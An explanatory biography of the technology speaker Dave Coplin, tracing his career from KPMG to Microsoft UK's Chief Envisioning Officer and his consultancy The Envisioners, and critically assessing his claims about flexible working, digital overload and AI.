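# Dave Coplin: from Microsoft UK's Chief Envisioning Officer to The Envisioners

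## How did Dave Coplin become Microsoft UK's Chief Envisioning Officer?

Dave Coplin is a British technology speaker and author who worked for Microsoft from 2005 to 2017. In his later years there, he was Chief Envisioning Officer at Microsoft UK, acting as the company's spokesperson on what technology could do for business and society. He left in September 2017 and has since worked through his own company, The Envisioners. The agency profile DBA Speakers' *Dave Coplin* now bills him as an authority on the future of work and the effects of AI, particularly generative AI. His career is of interest mainly because he first promoted technology while employed by a company that sells it, then continued to do so independently, speaking on AI and work.

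Coplin's role at Microsoft is usually called "technology evangelist", meaning someone a company employs to win public and business support for a technology, mainly by speaking and writing. None of his known job titles contained the word "evangelist", but Microsoft gave it to other staff, and their job descriptions help explain what the company was paying for. Mark Gayler, a Microsoft "Open Software Evangelist", had the job of helping customers and partners see the benefits of adopting Microsoft's platform, according to the notice for a talk he gave at the University of Zurich. The talk was about governments that publish their data for citizens to use, and how cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet instead of owning the machines) lets them do so quickly. It would have given officials in the audience a reason to buy cloud services, which Microsoft sells.

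Evangelists also carry information from the public back to the company. *Stefan Weitz Interviewed by Eric Enge* (Enge, 2011) introduced Microsoft's evangelist for search as someone who studied how people search and gathered outside feedback to improve the product. A good evangelist also does not sound like a salesperson, which is why a company would want one on its staff. One agency that books Coplin quotes a client who was pleased to hear him speak "without a sales pitch thrown in".

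### Manchester and KPMG

Coplin studied at Manchester Metropolitan University, whose School of Digital Arts lists him as a former student in *Dave Coplin*. The executive directory The Official Board, in its *Dave Coplin* entry, lists his degree as a BSc in Information Technology, completed in 1992. The agency Champions Speakers, in its profile *Dave Coplin*, gives the subject as Information Technology in Business and adds that his early jobs included graphic artist at Eston and Technology Services Manager at Lakeland Computer Services.

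The dates of those two jobs are unclear. In Qorus' *Exploring the potential futures*, an interview given after the pandemic, Coplin said he started work in the late 1980s. If so, he worked for some years before he graduated and may have held one or both jobs then, although Champions Speakers lists them after the degree.

He then spent about thirteen years in professional services in the UK, Canada and the Netherlands, according to *Dave Coplin*, a speaker biography from the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London. That figure fits the gap between his degree in 1992 and his start at Microsoft in 2005. He spent most of the period, and perhaps all of it, at KPMG, a large international accounting and consulting firm. Champions Speakers says he was there for the full thirteen years, while Vianet Group's *Board Changes* (2018), a stock exchange announcement of his appointment as a director, says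 he spent "over a decade" at KPMG in several countries. Vianet's wording is safer, because a full thirteen years would mean that Coplin joined KPMG in the year he graduated and had already left both earlier jobs.

Champions Speakers says he became Director of Technology Architecture in 1997 and that "Research" was added to his title in 1999. Vianet gives his last post as Director of the firm's Technology Architecture and Research Office. "Architecture" here means the overall design of an organisation's computer systems and how they fit together. The RSA mentions work on the foundations of a global IT infrastructure, which suggests Coplin was at least partly building systems for the firm itself. He therefore came to Microsoft knowing what it was like to be a large customer.

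### Consultant, policy adviser, head of search

Champions Speakers lists Coplin's first posts at Microsoft as Enterprise Strategy Consultant in 2005 and Senior Engagement Manager in 2006. Both were advisory jobs with business customers, and the RSA summarises the work as advice on the cost-effective use of technology.

Coplin also worked with government, either after this or at the same time. The RSA says he spent "a considerable amount of time" in the public sector, giving guidance on policy questions about cloud computing, open data, open government and the "consumerisation" of IT. Open data is information that public bodies release for anyone to reuse, and consumerisation is the spread into offices of devices and services that people first used at home. The agency Champions Speakers says he became Microsoft's National Technology Officer in 2009. The title would suit the policy work, but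 the agency's timeline is the only source for the date.

By early 2011 he had moved to Bing, the search engine Microsoft launched in 2009 to compete with Google. In March 2011, Bing's blog post *Privacy and serendipity* called him "Bing's Director of Search" when he appeared on a Guardian technology podcast. In October, a Bing post about the Parliamentary Internet Conference called him "Head of Search". He spoke there on the same programme as Ed Vazey, then the minister for communications, and Richard Allan, Facebook's policy director for the EU.

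At that conference, Coplin spoke about social networks and democracy, and about whether rural Britain had the connections it needed to produce global companies. Very little of this concerned Bing. In 2011 he was already doing a general spokesperson's job, though his title described a narrower one.

### When did the title begin?

According to Vianet's announcement, Coplin was Chief Envisioning Officer for seven years, "through to September 2017", which puts the start in 2010. Champions Speakers also gives 2010, but pages written at the time suggest he took on the role later and more gradually.

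Neither of Bing's 2011 posts used the title, but it appears in 2012 alongside Coplin's search job. *Microsoft UK's Director of Search on Windows 8, the multiscreen experience*, a Social Media Today interview from before Windows 8 went on sale that October, introduced him as "Microsoft UK's Chief Envisioning Officer, aka Director of Search". When asked about the name, Coplin said, "I use a range of job titles and that one is my favourite." The biography below the interview listed only his search post, Director of Search for Microsoft UK's Consumer and Online business.

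That biography was a stock text. In September 2012 the podcast series FIR Speakers & Speeches recorded a talk by Coplin in London and printed nearly the same paragraph. The podcast's introduction still called him "Director of Search UK at Microsoft", but the biography now called him "Chief Envisioning Officer for Bing in the UK". The rest of the sentence, about putting a spotlight on the potential of search, was unchanged. A title Coplin had liked to use for himself was now part of his official description, though his duties, on paper at least, were the same.

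His title then widened. Harriman House's *Dave Coplin*, an undated page from the publisher of his books, calls him Chief Envisioning Officer for Bing and for Microsoft's UK advertising and online business. In February 2013 Bing Ads, Microsoft's blog for advertisers, reported that "Microsoft's Chief Envisioning officer" had opened a search marketing conference in London. By September 2013 the RSA was calling him "Chief Envisioning Officer for Microsoft UK", wording that the blog Integral Options copied in *RSA Animate Re-Imagining Work* (2013). Advertising Week's *Dave Coplin* still used that title in 2016. In February of that year *Director Appointment* (2016), a stock exchange notice from the pub company Mitchells & Butlers, called him "Chief Envisioning Officer for Microsoft Limited", the group's British company.

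The seven years could still be right if they count from when Coplin began using the title informally. He said that he went by several titles at once, and by October 2011 he was already publishing his speeches on a website called The Envisioners, so he was using the word while Bing was calling him Head of Search. Bing's bloggers were also inconsistent about titles, using "Director" in March and "Head" in October, so their failure to mention a third title proves little.

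Vianet and Champions Speakers both wrote after Coplin had left Microsoft, and both probably relied on a CV he supplied, so their agreement on 2010 may be only one piece of evidence. Pages from the time support a title in public use from 2012, at first for Bing, and a post covering the whole of Microsoft UK from 2013 at the latest. Chief Envisioning Officer was therefore clearly his main job title for about five years. In the two years before that, he mostly worked in search, perhaps already using the envisioning title as well.

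### Where the name came from and what the job was

Several speaker agencies report that Coplin chose the title himself. Prime Performers Agency's *Dave Coplin* describes it as "an unusual title he gifted himself", and Raise the Bar's *Dave Coplin*, which dates from his time at Microsoft, uses nearly the same phrase. Both include a joke about the initials, saying that Coplin had once promised to be the CEO of a big company. The wording is so similar that the agencies surely worked from one text, most likely Coplin's.

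Coplin gave a fuller and more serious version to Qorus, a membership network for banks and insurers. When he started work, he said, the few people who understood personal computers worked beside business managers, looking for uses for the machines. Over time the technical staff grew impatient with everyone else, and by the early 2000s they had withdrawn to their server rooms and security policies. Coplin found himself describing the features of future products to people who cared more about the products than about their uses. So he and "a handful of similarly driven individuals" invented the role of Chief Envisioning Officer, to start conversations with the result a business wanted and discuss the technology later. They knew that commentators and even some customers would make fun of the name, but he said the job was "deadly serious".

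The two versions differ on whether Coplin acted alone. The interview is the better source because it is in his own words and flatters him less on that point. But it is a tidy recollection from years afterwards, and it leaves out the search job, although the earliest official form of the title tied it to Bing. In 2012 Coplin gave Bing more credit, telling Social Media Today that Microsoft, "and in particular Bing", had empowered him to do this work.

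The same 2012 interview describes the work most clearly. Coplin used "envisioning" to mean stepping back from the day's tasks to ask what a product or a business would look like in five or ten years, then letting the answer change what one did now. His job was to pull together developments from inside Microsoft and elsewhere, present them to customers and Microsoft's own staff, and start a conversation about what might follow, including what the government would need to do. His example was that if every wall, table and window could one day be a computer display, a company should start thinking about that before it happened.

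In practice the job consisted largely of conference speeches, interviews and, from 2013, books. It was also partly managerial, as the School of Digital Arts describes Coplin's last role as running a "thought leadership" strategy across Microsoft's UK business, aimed at government, customers and consumers. Thought leadership is a marketing term for winning a reputation through ideas, which suggests the post was similar to that of Microsoft's evangelists. Coplin could choose his subjects more freely than someone assigned to a single product, but his audiences were people Microsoft wanted to influence or sell to.

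### Mistakes in later biographies

Coplin's post was at Microsoft UK, but many biographies leave out the "UK". Bing Ads did so in February 2013, as did Workplace Insight, a trade publication, that November, when it described Coplin as a Microsoft employee who was "now its Chief Envisioning Officer". Champions Speakers and Prime Performers Agency still do. Readers could conclude that he was one of the company's top executives in the United States, but nothing in the record supports that. Another agency, Speak Out UK, adds to the confusion by playing on the initials, calling him "a former CEO (Chief Envisioning Officer) of Microsoft". The brackets make this more or less true, but if it is quoted without them, readers will think Coplin was Microsoft's chief executive.

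A clearer error dates from October 2020, when the Pensions and Lifetime Savings Association (PLSA), the trade body for UK workplace pensions, added Coplin to its board and issued a press release on 15 October (PLSA, 2020). The same day, Simon (2020) wrote in *PLSA appoints technology expert to board*, an article in the trade magazine Corporate Adviser, that Coplin had "25 years' experience working for Microsoft", as its "chief envisaging officer".

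Both details are wrong. Coplin worked at Microsoft for twelve years, from 2005 to 2017, and Vianet and Champions Speakers both give that figure. If he had been there for twenty-five years, he would have joined in 1992, the year of his degree, which would leave no time for KPMG.

The mistake could easily have come from Coplin's biographies, which regularly gave twenty-five years as the length of his whole working life. Mitchells & Butlers wrote in 2016 that he had advised businesses on technology "for over 25 years", and New Digital Age's *My Digital Hero* has a similar line a few words away from his Microsoft title. Raise the Bar mentions "over 25 years in the technology industry" and "his day job with Microsoft" in a single sentence, and a reporter in a hurry could conflate the two.

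## What did Coplin argue as Microsoft's public evangelist?

Between 2011 and 2017, Coplin made much the same argument in speeches, interviews and two short books. He said people had taken up new technology quickly but mostly used it to do old things faster, and that they would gain far more by changing how they worked. His examples came first from social networks and search, then from offices and email, and later from artificial intelligence.

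### Social networks and search

At the Parliamentary Internet Conference in October 2011, Coplin said that the technology revolution was both over and just beginning. According to Bing's report of the speech, he meant that people had got used to technology in their everyday lives, and that the real opportunities appear only once they have. Social networks were his main example. He thought their value lay both in the messages and in the connections people make to communicate, which turn a network of machines into a network of people.

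The internet lets a company reach customers anywhere, so Coplin saw almost nothing to stop the next global success from coming out of rural areas such as North Wales, Cumbria or Dorset, provided it had a good enough connection. But rural firms were already struggling against global competition in a recession, and poor connections held them back. He ended by saying that people and machines could achieve more together than separately, if society managed the change well.

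In September 2012 he gave the keynote at a Dell event on social media for business. In the talk, which FIR Speakers & Speeches recorded, he said search was becoming more about "doing" and less about "finding". A search engine built for doing would help to book a table, for example, rather than just list restaurants. The prediction was convenient for someone promoting Bing, which was far behind Google, because a change in the purpose of search would give users a reason to switch.

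### Business Reimagined and "Re-Imagining Work"

Coplin's best-known argument is about offices. He made it in a talk at the RSA in April 2013 and at greater length in a book that June, and the RSA then animated the talk, according to Microsoft's *Is it possible to be more engaged, more productive and happier*.

In the first chapter of *Business Reimagined* (2013), Coplin traces office work back to the factory. Artisans sold finished objects, but factories paid workers for hours spent on one step of a process. Offices inherited this arrangement. They also had a good reason to gather everyone in one building, because for years most people could use a computer only there, and later could get on the network only there. Laptops, phones and the internet removed that reason, yet companies kept the commute and the fixed hours. They also kept rewarding people for following a process, so employees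 lost sight of what their work was for and stopped caring about it.

In the talk, *Re-Imagining Work*, Coplin also argued that most products are now good enough ("you can't really buy a bad car these days"), so companies have to compete through new ideas, and that employees who spend the day answering email have no time to think of any. One of the book's examples is Blockbuster, the video rental chain, which improved its processes and cut late fines while Netflix found a better way to get films into people's homes.

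Coplin thought open-plan offices made all this worse. Companies removed the walls so that people would talk to each other, and people responded by putting on headphones and emailing colleagues three desks away. Borrowing from Ben Hammersley, the technology writer who wrote the book's foreword, he compared workers in an open office to antelope on the savannah, always exposed and nervous. The managers are the predators, sitting at the edge of the floor with their own screens hidden. Coplin said that people who are watched like this follow the herd and do not think creatively.

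Metro's interview with Coplin, *Work isn't working*, cited two studies to support his argument. One found that Danish workers in open-plan offices took 62% more sick days than those with their own rooms, and the other, from two American universities, found lower motivation and productivity. These results suggest that open offices are bad for people, but they don't show that Coplin's explanation was right, since noise or the spread of colds could also account for the sick days.

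His remedy was flexible working, which means letting employees choose, within limits, where and when they work. Coplin complained that people took the phrase to mean "working from home". He meant choosing the best place for each task, which might be the office, a customer's premises or a library in Banbury. He also wanted companies to adopt flexible working as a strategy for everyone, because offering it to only a few employees as a perk causes resentment.

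The main obstacle, he said, was trust, particularly between colleagues. Citing studies "that we did", he described office staff looking at an absent colleague's desk and thinking, "I wonder how his patio's coming on?" The absent colleague guesses this, feels guilty, and sends extra emails to look busy, which destroys the advantage of being away. Coplin admitted to Workplace Insight that flexible working also burdens employees at first, since they have to decide every day where and how to work.

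### Where the 71% figure comes from

Coplin opened the RSA talk with a study showing that 71% of the American workforce "is not happy at work". The number comes from a Gallup poll that Blacksmith and Harter reported in *Majority of American Workers Not Engaged in Their Jobs*. Gallup telephoned 2,341 employed adults between July and September 2011 and scored their answers about 12 aspects of their workplace. The margin of error was three percentage points.

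The 71% combines workers who were "not engaged" with workers who were "actively disengaged". Gallup put the actively disengaged group near its earlier high of 20%, so about half of all workers were "not engaged". Coplin quoted Gallup's wording correctly in the book, but then concluded that fewer than a third of workers "feel happy and productive". Engaged workers were those involved in and enthusiastic about their work, but a person can lack enthusiasm for a job without being unhappy in it.

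The poll is also weak support for Coplin's view that technology is "part of the problem". Gallup found engagement at about the same level as in 2001 and 2002, before smartphones and social networks were common, and Gallup (2013) later reported a nearly identical figure of 70%. Since the figure barely moved while office technology changed so much, it probably has other causes. Its stability fits better with his claim that the basic structure of work has stayed the same. The sample also included people in every kind of job, many of whom have no desk or work email. However, people with some college education were less engaged than people without it, which gives Coplin some support because he was writing about office workers.

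### Does flexible working raise productivity?

*Re-imagining Work*, the page about the film by its animators, Cognitive Media, says "every study shows" that flexible workers put in more time than office-bound colleagues. This is an odd selling point for Coplin's argument. He wanted work judged by how much people get done and how well, not by hours, and he thought much of the extra activity came from guilt.

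The best evidence came a decade later, from a randomised trial at Trip.com, a large Chinese travel company, which Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) reported in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*. The trial ran from August 2021 to January 2022 and covered 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance. Those born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while everyone else came in all week. Because the company assigned the groups by birthday, any difference between them was unlikely to be due to the kind of people who ask to work at home.

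Over the six months, 4.8% of the hybrid group left the company, a rate one-third lower than the office group's 7.2%. The hybrid group were also more satisfied with their work. Bloom and colleagues found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or in the amount of code engineers wrote. Managers had expected hybrid working to lower productivity by 2.6% on average, but after the trial they thought it raised productivity by 1.0%.

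These results support part of what Coplin said. Trip.com measured no loss from trusting its staff, and it kept more of them. But Coplin's main reason for flexible working was that it would make people more creative, and the trial showed no sign of that, since both groups scored equally well on innovation in the company's reviews. The trial did not fully test his idea, though, because Trip.com chose the two days, while Coplin wanted employees to choose where to work to suit the task.

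Other research is less encouraging about fully remote work. Bloom and colleagues note that earlier studies often found it lowered productivity, although most of them looked at call centres, data entry and similar jobs. *A systematic review of the research on telework and organizational economic performance* covers several studies that link remote work to better perceived performance, but it calls for better studies. Its findings match the trial's on staff turnover, which appears to be lower when remote work is voluntary. Overall, there is good evidence that flexible working helps keep staff, but only weak evidence for the gains in creativity that Coplin promised.

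### The Rise of the Humans

Coplin's second book, published in May 2014, was about what he called the digital deluge, the flood of messages and data that distracts people from useful work. Ten days after publication, he told a conference in Glasgow that he had gone into technology because *Star Trek* presented it as a force for good. Twenty years later, he said, "I don't see this great release, I see a prison" (Macleod, 2014, *Star Trek teaches you that technology is supposed to be a force*).

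He put most of the blame on users. Microsoft's *Civil Service Live 2014* (2014), a notice for another talk, summed up his view as "The problem is us". Microsoft's *The Rise of the Humans*, a blog post about the book, describes the habit. Someone who looks at a notification goes on to check email and social media, then needs up to 23 minutes to concentrate again on the original task. People put up with this partly because they mistake an empty inbox for a day's work. They also enjoy it. Mary Branscombe's ZDNet review, *Don't sleepwalk into the future*, mentions the quick "dopamine hit" of looking at something new and the pride people take in being busy.

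Coplin compared all this to bad eating. People "snack" on scraps of information without going deep, or "binge" on it without stopping to understand the context. He expected people to get over these habits because he saw them as the growing pains of the first generation to live with so much data.

The 23-minute figure is less reliable than it looks. In The Register's review, *How many times did you check your phone while reading this*, Simon Rockman traces it to Microsoft research on programmers, while Branscombe gives a range of 15 to 23 minutes. The time surely depends on the task and the interruption, so the figure is best read as a sign that interruptions take up more time than they seem to.

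For individuals, the advice was practical:

- Turn off some notifications, and do one thing at a time.
- Stop treating email as the measure of a productive day. Everyone always has new mail, so there is no need to check.
- Use filters and recommendations to cut down the flood, but know when software is filtering what you see, or you may never come across anything new.

Coplin did not want people to give up their devices, and thought they should learn when technology helps and when it gets in the way. His model was Alexander Graham Bell, who refused to have a telephone in his laboratory. (In Glasgow, Coplin had jokingly called Bell "a bastard" for inventing a machine that connects people with the whole world and disconnects them from the room they are in.)

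Coplin wanted organisations to share data between departments and give it to the staff who deal with customers, so that they could solve problems themselves. He also wanted companies to agree ground rules with customers about personal data. Without them, he argued, the two sides would be divided by what he called the "creepy valley", the gap between helpful and intrusive uses of what a company knows about someone.

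In September 2014 he gave a talk on the book at Microsoft's research division. The abstract, in Microsoft Research's *ResearchNext* (2014), matches the book's jacket text almost word for word. Both present the deluge as an opportunity, provided people "rise to that potential".

### From data to artificial intelligence

The later chapters of *The Rise of the Humans* deal with machine learning, in which software learns from data without programmers writing out every rule. Coplin expected it to replace much hand-written software, and concluded that understanding data would matter more than learning to code. He argued that people would stay in charge because machines can only answer the questions people give them. This was a fair description of the systems of 2014, but his reassurance depended on their limitations.

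Three months later he made a much bolder forecast, telling The Telegraph that algorithms would run the City of London within ten years and that bankers and analysts would be redundant (Burn-Callander 2014, *Bankers beware*). He based this on Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1980s robotics that complex mathematics is easy for computers but moving around and picking things up is hard. He therefore expected nurses and chefs to be safer than bankers. City AM's *Robots won't take all City jobs* called ten years "a tight timeframe". That proved too short, as the City still employed large numbers of bankers and analysts in August 2024. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the book, in which Coplin told readers that machines would not replace them if they worked on their critical thinking and creativity.

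By 2015 he was arguing more often against fear of AI. In a guest post for the software company Intelliflo, *The rise of the humans starts here* (2015), he accepted that algorithms would answer emails and plan projects, and said people should use the time saved to attempt more ambitious work. "Our aspiration should be to do things differently," he wrote. At an AI conference in 2016 he called AI the most important technology anyone was working on and dismissed "pointless rhetoric about humans vs machines", according to Business Insider's *Microsoft exec*. He also asked whether the right people were writing the algorithms, and what biases they and their companies would build in. Those questions applied to Microsoft too, which he named among the companies developing AI.

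### Microsoft's interest in the message

Microsoft paid Coplin's salary, sold software and cloud services for flexible working, and used his books as marketing. In his launch post for Microsoft (2014), Coplin described the second book as part of the "Microsoft Business Reimagined series". Readers could get the first book as a free ebook, but by completing the sign-up form reproduced with Harriman House's *Pathways Reviews*, they gave Microsoft permission to email them about new products.

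Coplin's conflict of interest matters most where he recommended a type of product. In *Business Reimagined* he argued that social networks inside companies would give employees more power, and his main example was Yammer, which Microsoft had bought in 2012. PC Pro's reviewer noted "a certain amount of 'well he would say that, wouldn't he?'" and complained that rivals such as Google "might as well not exist in this book". His account of Yammer is therefore poor evidence that such networks work, or that Yammer is a good one. The conflict matters less for his views on open-plan offices or trust between colleagues, which readers can check against independent research.

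Coplin's attacks on email did little harm to Microsoft, his employer and the maker of the email program Outlook, because the alternative he recommended was also a Microsoft product. Blaming users for their bad habits also suited the company, since it drew attention away from its software design. But Coplin did directly criticize one Microsoft design. Rockman reports that he called the pop-up alerts for new email, which Microsoft calls "toast", counterproductive.

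Reviewers mostly liked the books, though many of the surviving reviews are copies on the website of the publisher, which had good reason to choose favourable ones. Even these contain similar complaints about a lack of substance. People Management called the first book a "top-line primer" and said cynics would notice that most of its examples were other high-tech companies. ZDNet's review said the book did "little more than make you think and whet your appetite". Rockman expected the second book to start promoting Microsoft products and was surprised that it never did, but he also found that it offered a way of thinking and no solutions. In *Re-Imagining Effective Work*, the independent blogger Sampson (2014) agreed with much of the first book and highlighted its point that new technology achieves little unless a company's culture changes too.

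Branscombe also noticed that Coplin rarely mentioned Microsoft's products in the second book. Yet she recommended it as a great overview of the company's thinking under Satya Nadella, who had become chief executive that year, and as a guide to why its new machine learning service might matter. Coplin could still be useful to Microsoft without naming its products, because readers who accepted his general argument would have a reason to buy them.

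## What is The Envisioners, and what does Coplin say about AI there?

The Envisioners is the company through which Coplin has given paid talks, advised organisations and written reports since leaving Microsoft in September 2017. He kept the title Chief Envisioning Officer and most of his message. He argues that people should use AI to extend what they can do, and that they have more to gain from it than to fear.

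Most of Coplin's known comments on AI are from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) to a wide public. The main sources for the years since then are the agencies that sell his talks.

### Leaving Microsoft

The trade press reported Coplin's departure from Microsoft on 5 September 2017. In a statement printed in Daily Research News Online's *Microsoft Veteran Launches 'Envisioning' Consultancy* (2017), he thanked the company for letting him "raise my freak flag high", build his own brand and work in his own way. He said it was time to make some changes.

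This explains little, since Coplin made no complaint about Microsoft and did not say what he could do outside the company that he could not do there. His mention of his brand may be the best clue. By 2017 he had two books, an unusual job title and a following at conferences, and he probably thought he could make a living from them without an employer.

The consultancy's stated purpose was to help people understand the good technology could do, while being realistic about the obstacles and how to overcome them. Coplin said he would help "organisations, brands and humans" become part of a "truly 21st century society". That description could cover almost any work a technology speaker might take on. It is also close to what he had been doing at Microsoft, and the main change was who paid him.

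### How old is The Envisioners?

The consultancy was news in 2017, but its name dates back to at least October 2011, when Bing was linking to Coplin's blog at The Envisioners' web address. Companies House's *Company Overview for THE ENVISIONERS LIMITED*, an entry in the official register of British companies, gives the date of incorporation as 17 March 2015. Coplin and one other person have been directors since that day. He was therefore a director for about two and a half years while still at Microsoft, though it is unclear what business, if any, the company did in that time.

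Other sources give different founding dates. Vianet told investors in 2018 that Coplin had founded The Envisioners Ltd in 2009, while the agency Speakers Associates dates the consultancy to 2017 in its profile *Dave Coplin*.

The best explanation is that each date marks a different stage, though this is an inference. Coplin probably began using the name in 2009, perhaps for the blog, then registered a company in 2015 and made it his full-time business in 2017. If so, the only mistake in Vianet's wording is applying the 2009 date to the limited company.

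Coplin could also have had an earlier company that has since closed, but Vianet's announcement makes this less likely. Stock market rules required the announcement to list every directorship he had held in the previous five years, and it listed only The Envisioners and Mitchells & Butlers. He would therefore have had to leave any earlier company by March 2013.

### How the business works

Coplin sells talks, advice and written work. The talks are the easiest to document because several agencies advertise them. According to DBA Speakers, he adapts each one to the client's aims, stays afterwards to answer questions, and can present online from his own broadcast studio. He also makes short videos that organisers can use to attract an audience.

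Two agencies publish guide prices for Coplin's talks. One gives £7,500 to £12,499, and Raise the Bar gives £10,000 to £19,999 for a talk in person in the UK. Neither price is dated, and Raise the Bar's could be old because its profile of him dates from his time at Microsoft. The client pays these prices, and the agency would normally keep a share. A fee of around £10,000 to £12,500 would fit both ranges.

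Coplin's consulting work is less clearly documented. A speaker profile from the technology conference ICT Spring, *Dave Coplin*, lists Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Barclays, Ernst & Young and Vodafone among the organisations he has worked with, along with the Crown Prosecution Service, the UK Parliament, and Oxford and Cambridge universities. It does not describe his work for each. Speakers Associates lists many of them as keynote clients, so some may have hired him only for a single speech.

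Some of this work may also predate the consultancy. ICT Spring's list covers a career of more than 25 years, and one testimonial on Speakers Associates' page is for a talk Coplin gave in Malta in 2016, when he still worked for Microsoft. The client list is good evidence that large organisations have wanted to hear from him, but it gives little indication of how much advice The Envisioners sells.

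*Quantum Leap*, a report on the future of small businesses, is the best-documented piece of commissioned work. Coplin wrote it for the bank Virgin Money, which published it in May 2022 while launching an online money-management service for small firms. In a story set in 2050, a business owner called Sam owes much of her success to her bank, which finds her a niche in the market, introduces her to a customer and approves a loan before she asks for one. Coplin may well believe that banks will work like this, but the forecast also suited Virgin Money's interests.

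The company's size is unclear. Companies House lists it as an active private company in IT consultancy, with accounts filed up to March 2024, but the entry has no figures for income, profit or staff. The agencies offer only Coplin, so The Envisioners is probably a very small firm built around him.

Coplin no longer depends on a single employer, as he did at Microsoft, but he still depends on the technology industry. His client list includes Microsoft, Google and Facebook, which all develop AI. No evidence suggests that any of them tells him what to say, but a speaker who wants bookings from technology companies, and from businesses that have just bought their products, has a reason to stay optimistic.

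### The message on generative AI

Coplin's current talk, "The Rise of the Humans: Learning to thrive in a generative AI world", is about a choice between efficiency and effectiveness, according to Speakers Associates. A company that wants efficiency uses AI to do its existing work faster, while one that wants effectiveness decides what result it wants and may then change the work completely. An insurer, for example, could use a chatbot to answer complaints more quickly, or use AI to find out why customers complain and fix the cause.

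The agency says most AI strategies aim at efficiency, and that generative AI makes a company's culture and its people's decisions matter more. It promises to show leaders where the larger gains are, but its summary doesn't explain how to find them.

These are the agency's words, but they match what Coplin has said himself. In an undated interview with New Digital Age, after he left Microsoft, he attacked the "tyranny" of efficiency and asked, "what good is an efficient product or service that nobody loves?" He advised starting with the outcome and working backwards. In 2013, he had similarly complained that offices used new technology to do old things faster.

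The message has therefore changed less than the talk's title suggests. "The Rise of the Humans" is the name of his 2014 book, and the summary in *Dave Coplin*, from another agency, London Speaker Bureau, may be partly recycled too. It begins by saying that organisations have probably learned more about technology in the past two years than many had in the last ten. People often said this about the pandemic, and Coplin called a similar claim "glib" but "probably true" in an interview with Champions Speakers around the end of 2020. The summary could easily have started as an advertisement for a talk about the pandemic, with generative AI added later.

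The argument Coplin reuses may still be right. If companies have always used new technology to speed up old work, they may well do the same with generative AI. But he developed the argument for email and smartphones, and it does not cover the main way generative AI differs from them, which is that it can do some of the thinking and writing he expected to leave to people.

### What "humans plus machines" means

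Speaking agencies list "Humans Plus Machines" among Coplin's topics. The phrase is a reply to "humans versus machines", which he dismissed as pointless rhetoric in 2016. He told New Digital Age that his job was to describe a future in which "humans work in harmony with the machines", with AI and robotics helping people achieve more than they could alone. He had ended his 2011 speech on the internet with the same idea.

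In the Champions Speakers interview, Coplin was at his most specific about which tasks should go to machines. He said AI "basically works on patterns", so in a profession that also does, such as accountancy, "there's an element that we can replicate with AI". He was thinking of software that takes over many of the small jobs in an office worker's day. This was much milder than his 2014 forecast about bankers.

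"What AI really offers us is free time," he went on, and future success would depend on what people chose to do with it. This is the most important step in his argument, and also the weakest. A self-employed accountant who saves ten hours a week can use them for new clients or go home early, but an employed accountant may not have that choice, because the employer can give the same work to fewer people. Coplin advised managers to ask their staff how technology could make their lives easier, but he did not explain why a company would let employees keep the time saved.

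*Quantum Leap* has the same problem. In the 2050 story, Sam has an avatar, a digital copy of herself that can act for her in business. While she sleeps, the avatar works on a deal with a Dutch council, then prepares a briefing for the client. Sam reads the briefing, gives it a thumbs up and gets on with her day. She also has the good business idea of giving virtual agents small flaws so that people find them less intimidating. But the avatar does most of the work described, and the story doesn't explain why an avatar that capable would need Sam's approval for long.

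The report also shows how hard it is to forecast AI. Coplin compared AI to a car, with the algorithm as the engine and data as the fuel, and expected quantum computing to provide the next big "engine upgrade". Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines. He was right that AI was about to improve enormously and that data would be part of the reason, but ChatGPT, which appeared six months later, ran on conventional chips. The same report does warn that predicting the future "rarely ever works", and it advises small firms to be adaptable instead.

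### What people need to learn

Coplin thinks schools are preparing children for "a Victorian production line that has long since ceased to exist". In response, he turned his usual talk into a stage show for children, parents and teachers, which he described as a cross between a pantomime and a TED talk. He first performed it with a robot, an algorithm and a ukulele, for more than a thousand people in a northern English town. He told New Digital Age that he had since taken it to thousands more.

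He has been clearer about what is wrong with schools than about what they should teach. The interview refers to skills "fit for purpose" for the future without listing them. Elsewhere he recommends general habits. He told Champions Speakers that young people starting work should learn to listen properly, which means asking why someone is saying something as well as hearing the words. He also valued curiosity, continual learning and comfort with ambiguity. In *Quantum Leap* he said that translation technology had made learning a foreign language for business optional.

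This advice is sensible, but it would have been just as sensible before AI. It is also hard to act on, since a school can't easily replace a subject with "curiosity". Coplin's earlier emphasis on critical thinking and creativity was a little more concrete, although generative AI has since made it less clear that creative work is safe from automation.

### Regulation, safety and catastrophic risk

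Coplin has mostly treated fear of AI as an obstacle to using it. While he was at Microsoft, the company published Trotman's *Fears that robots will take over are holding back technology*, in which Coplin called lack of trust in AI, and the fear of being "taken over", a major barrier to closer relationships between people and technology. After leaving, he told New Digital Age that the media and popular culture had spread "biased, unrealistic rhetoric" about the dangers of a digital world. He wanted evangelists who would show people the benefits "instead of pandering to the fears of misuse".

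He acknowledges that there are risks. In the same interview, he praised people who see the potential for deliberate or accidental misuse and look for practical ways to reduce it. *Quantum Leap* also warns that quantum computers will break the encryption businesses rely on, and says firms of every size will need to prepare.

His fullest known comment on the most serious risks is also in *Quantum Leap*. He defined "general AI" as the point at which computers can "think and act better than humans", and said it seemed increasingly likely. He said people usually imagine that it will end with human life being destroyed, and blamed this on films, joking about Arnold Schwarzenegger. He wrote that "rather than fear the uprising, we must welcome our new robot overlords", and added that people would have to learn to use the machines' power to "extend our reach, not replace us".

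The line about overlords is plainly a joke, but no argument follows it. If computers could think and act better than humans, people would need some reason to expect to stay in control. Coplin had offered one in 2014, when he said that machines could only answer the questions people gave them. That reason would not apply to general AI as he defined it, or even to Sam's avatar, which acts independently on her behalf. Some AI researchers take the danger of losing control seriously, for reasons that do not depend on films.

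Coplin has made no known statement on how governments should regulate AI or on the safety testing of AI models. ICT Spring says the UK government often seeks his advice on AI and robotics policy, but does not say what he has recommended. He has also made no known comment since 2022 on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so his views may have changed as the technology improved.

### Is AI adding to workers or replacing them?

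Coplin predicts that AI will mostly add to what workers can do, and he advises companies to use it that way. Employment evidence can test only the prediction, and a recent UK survey gives it mixed support.

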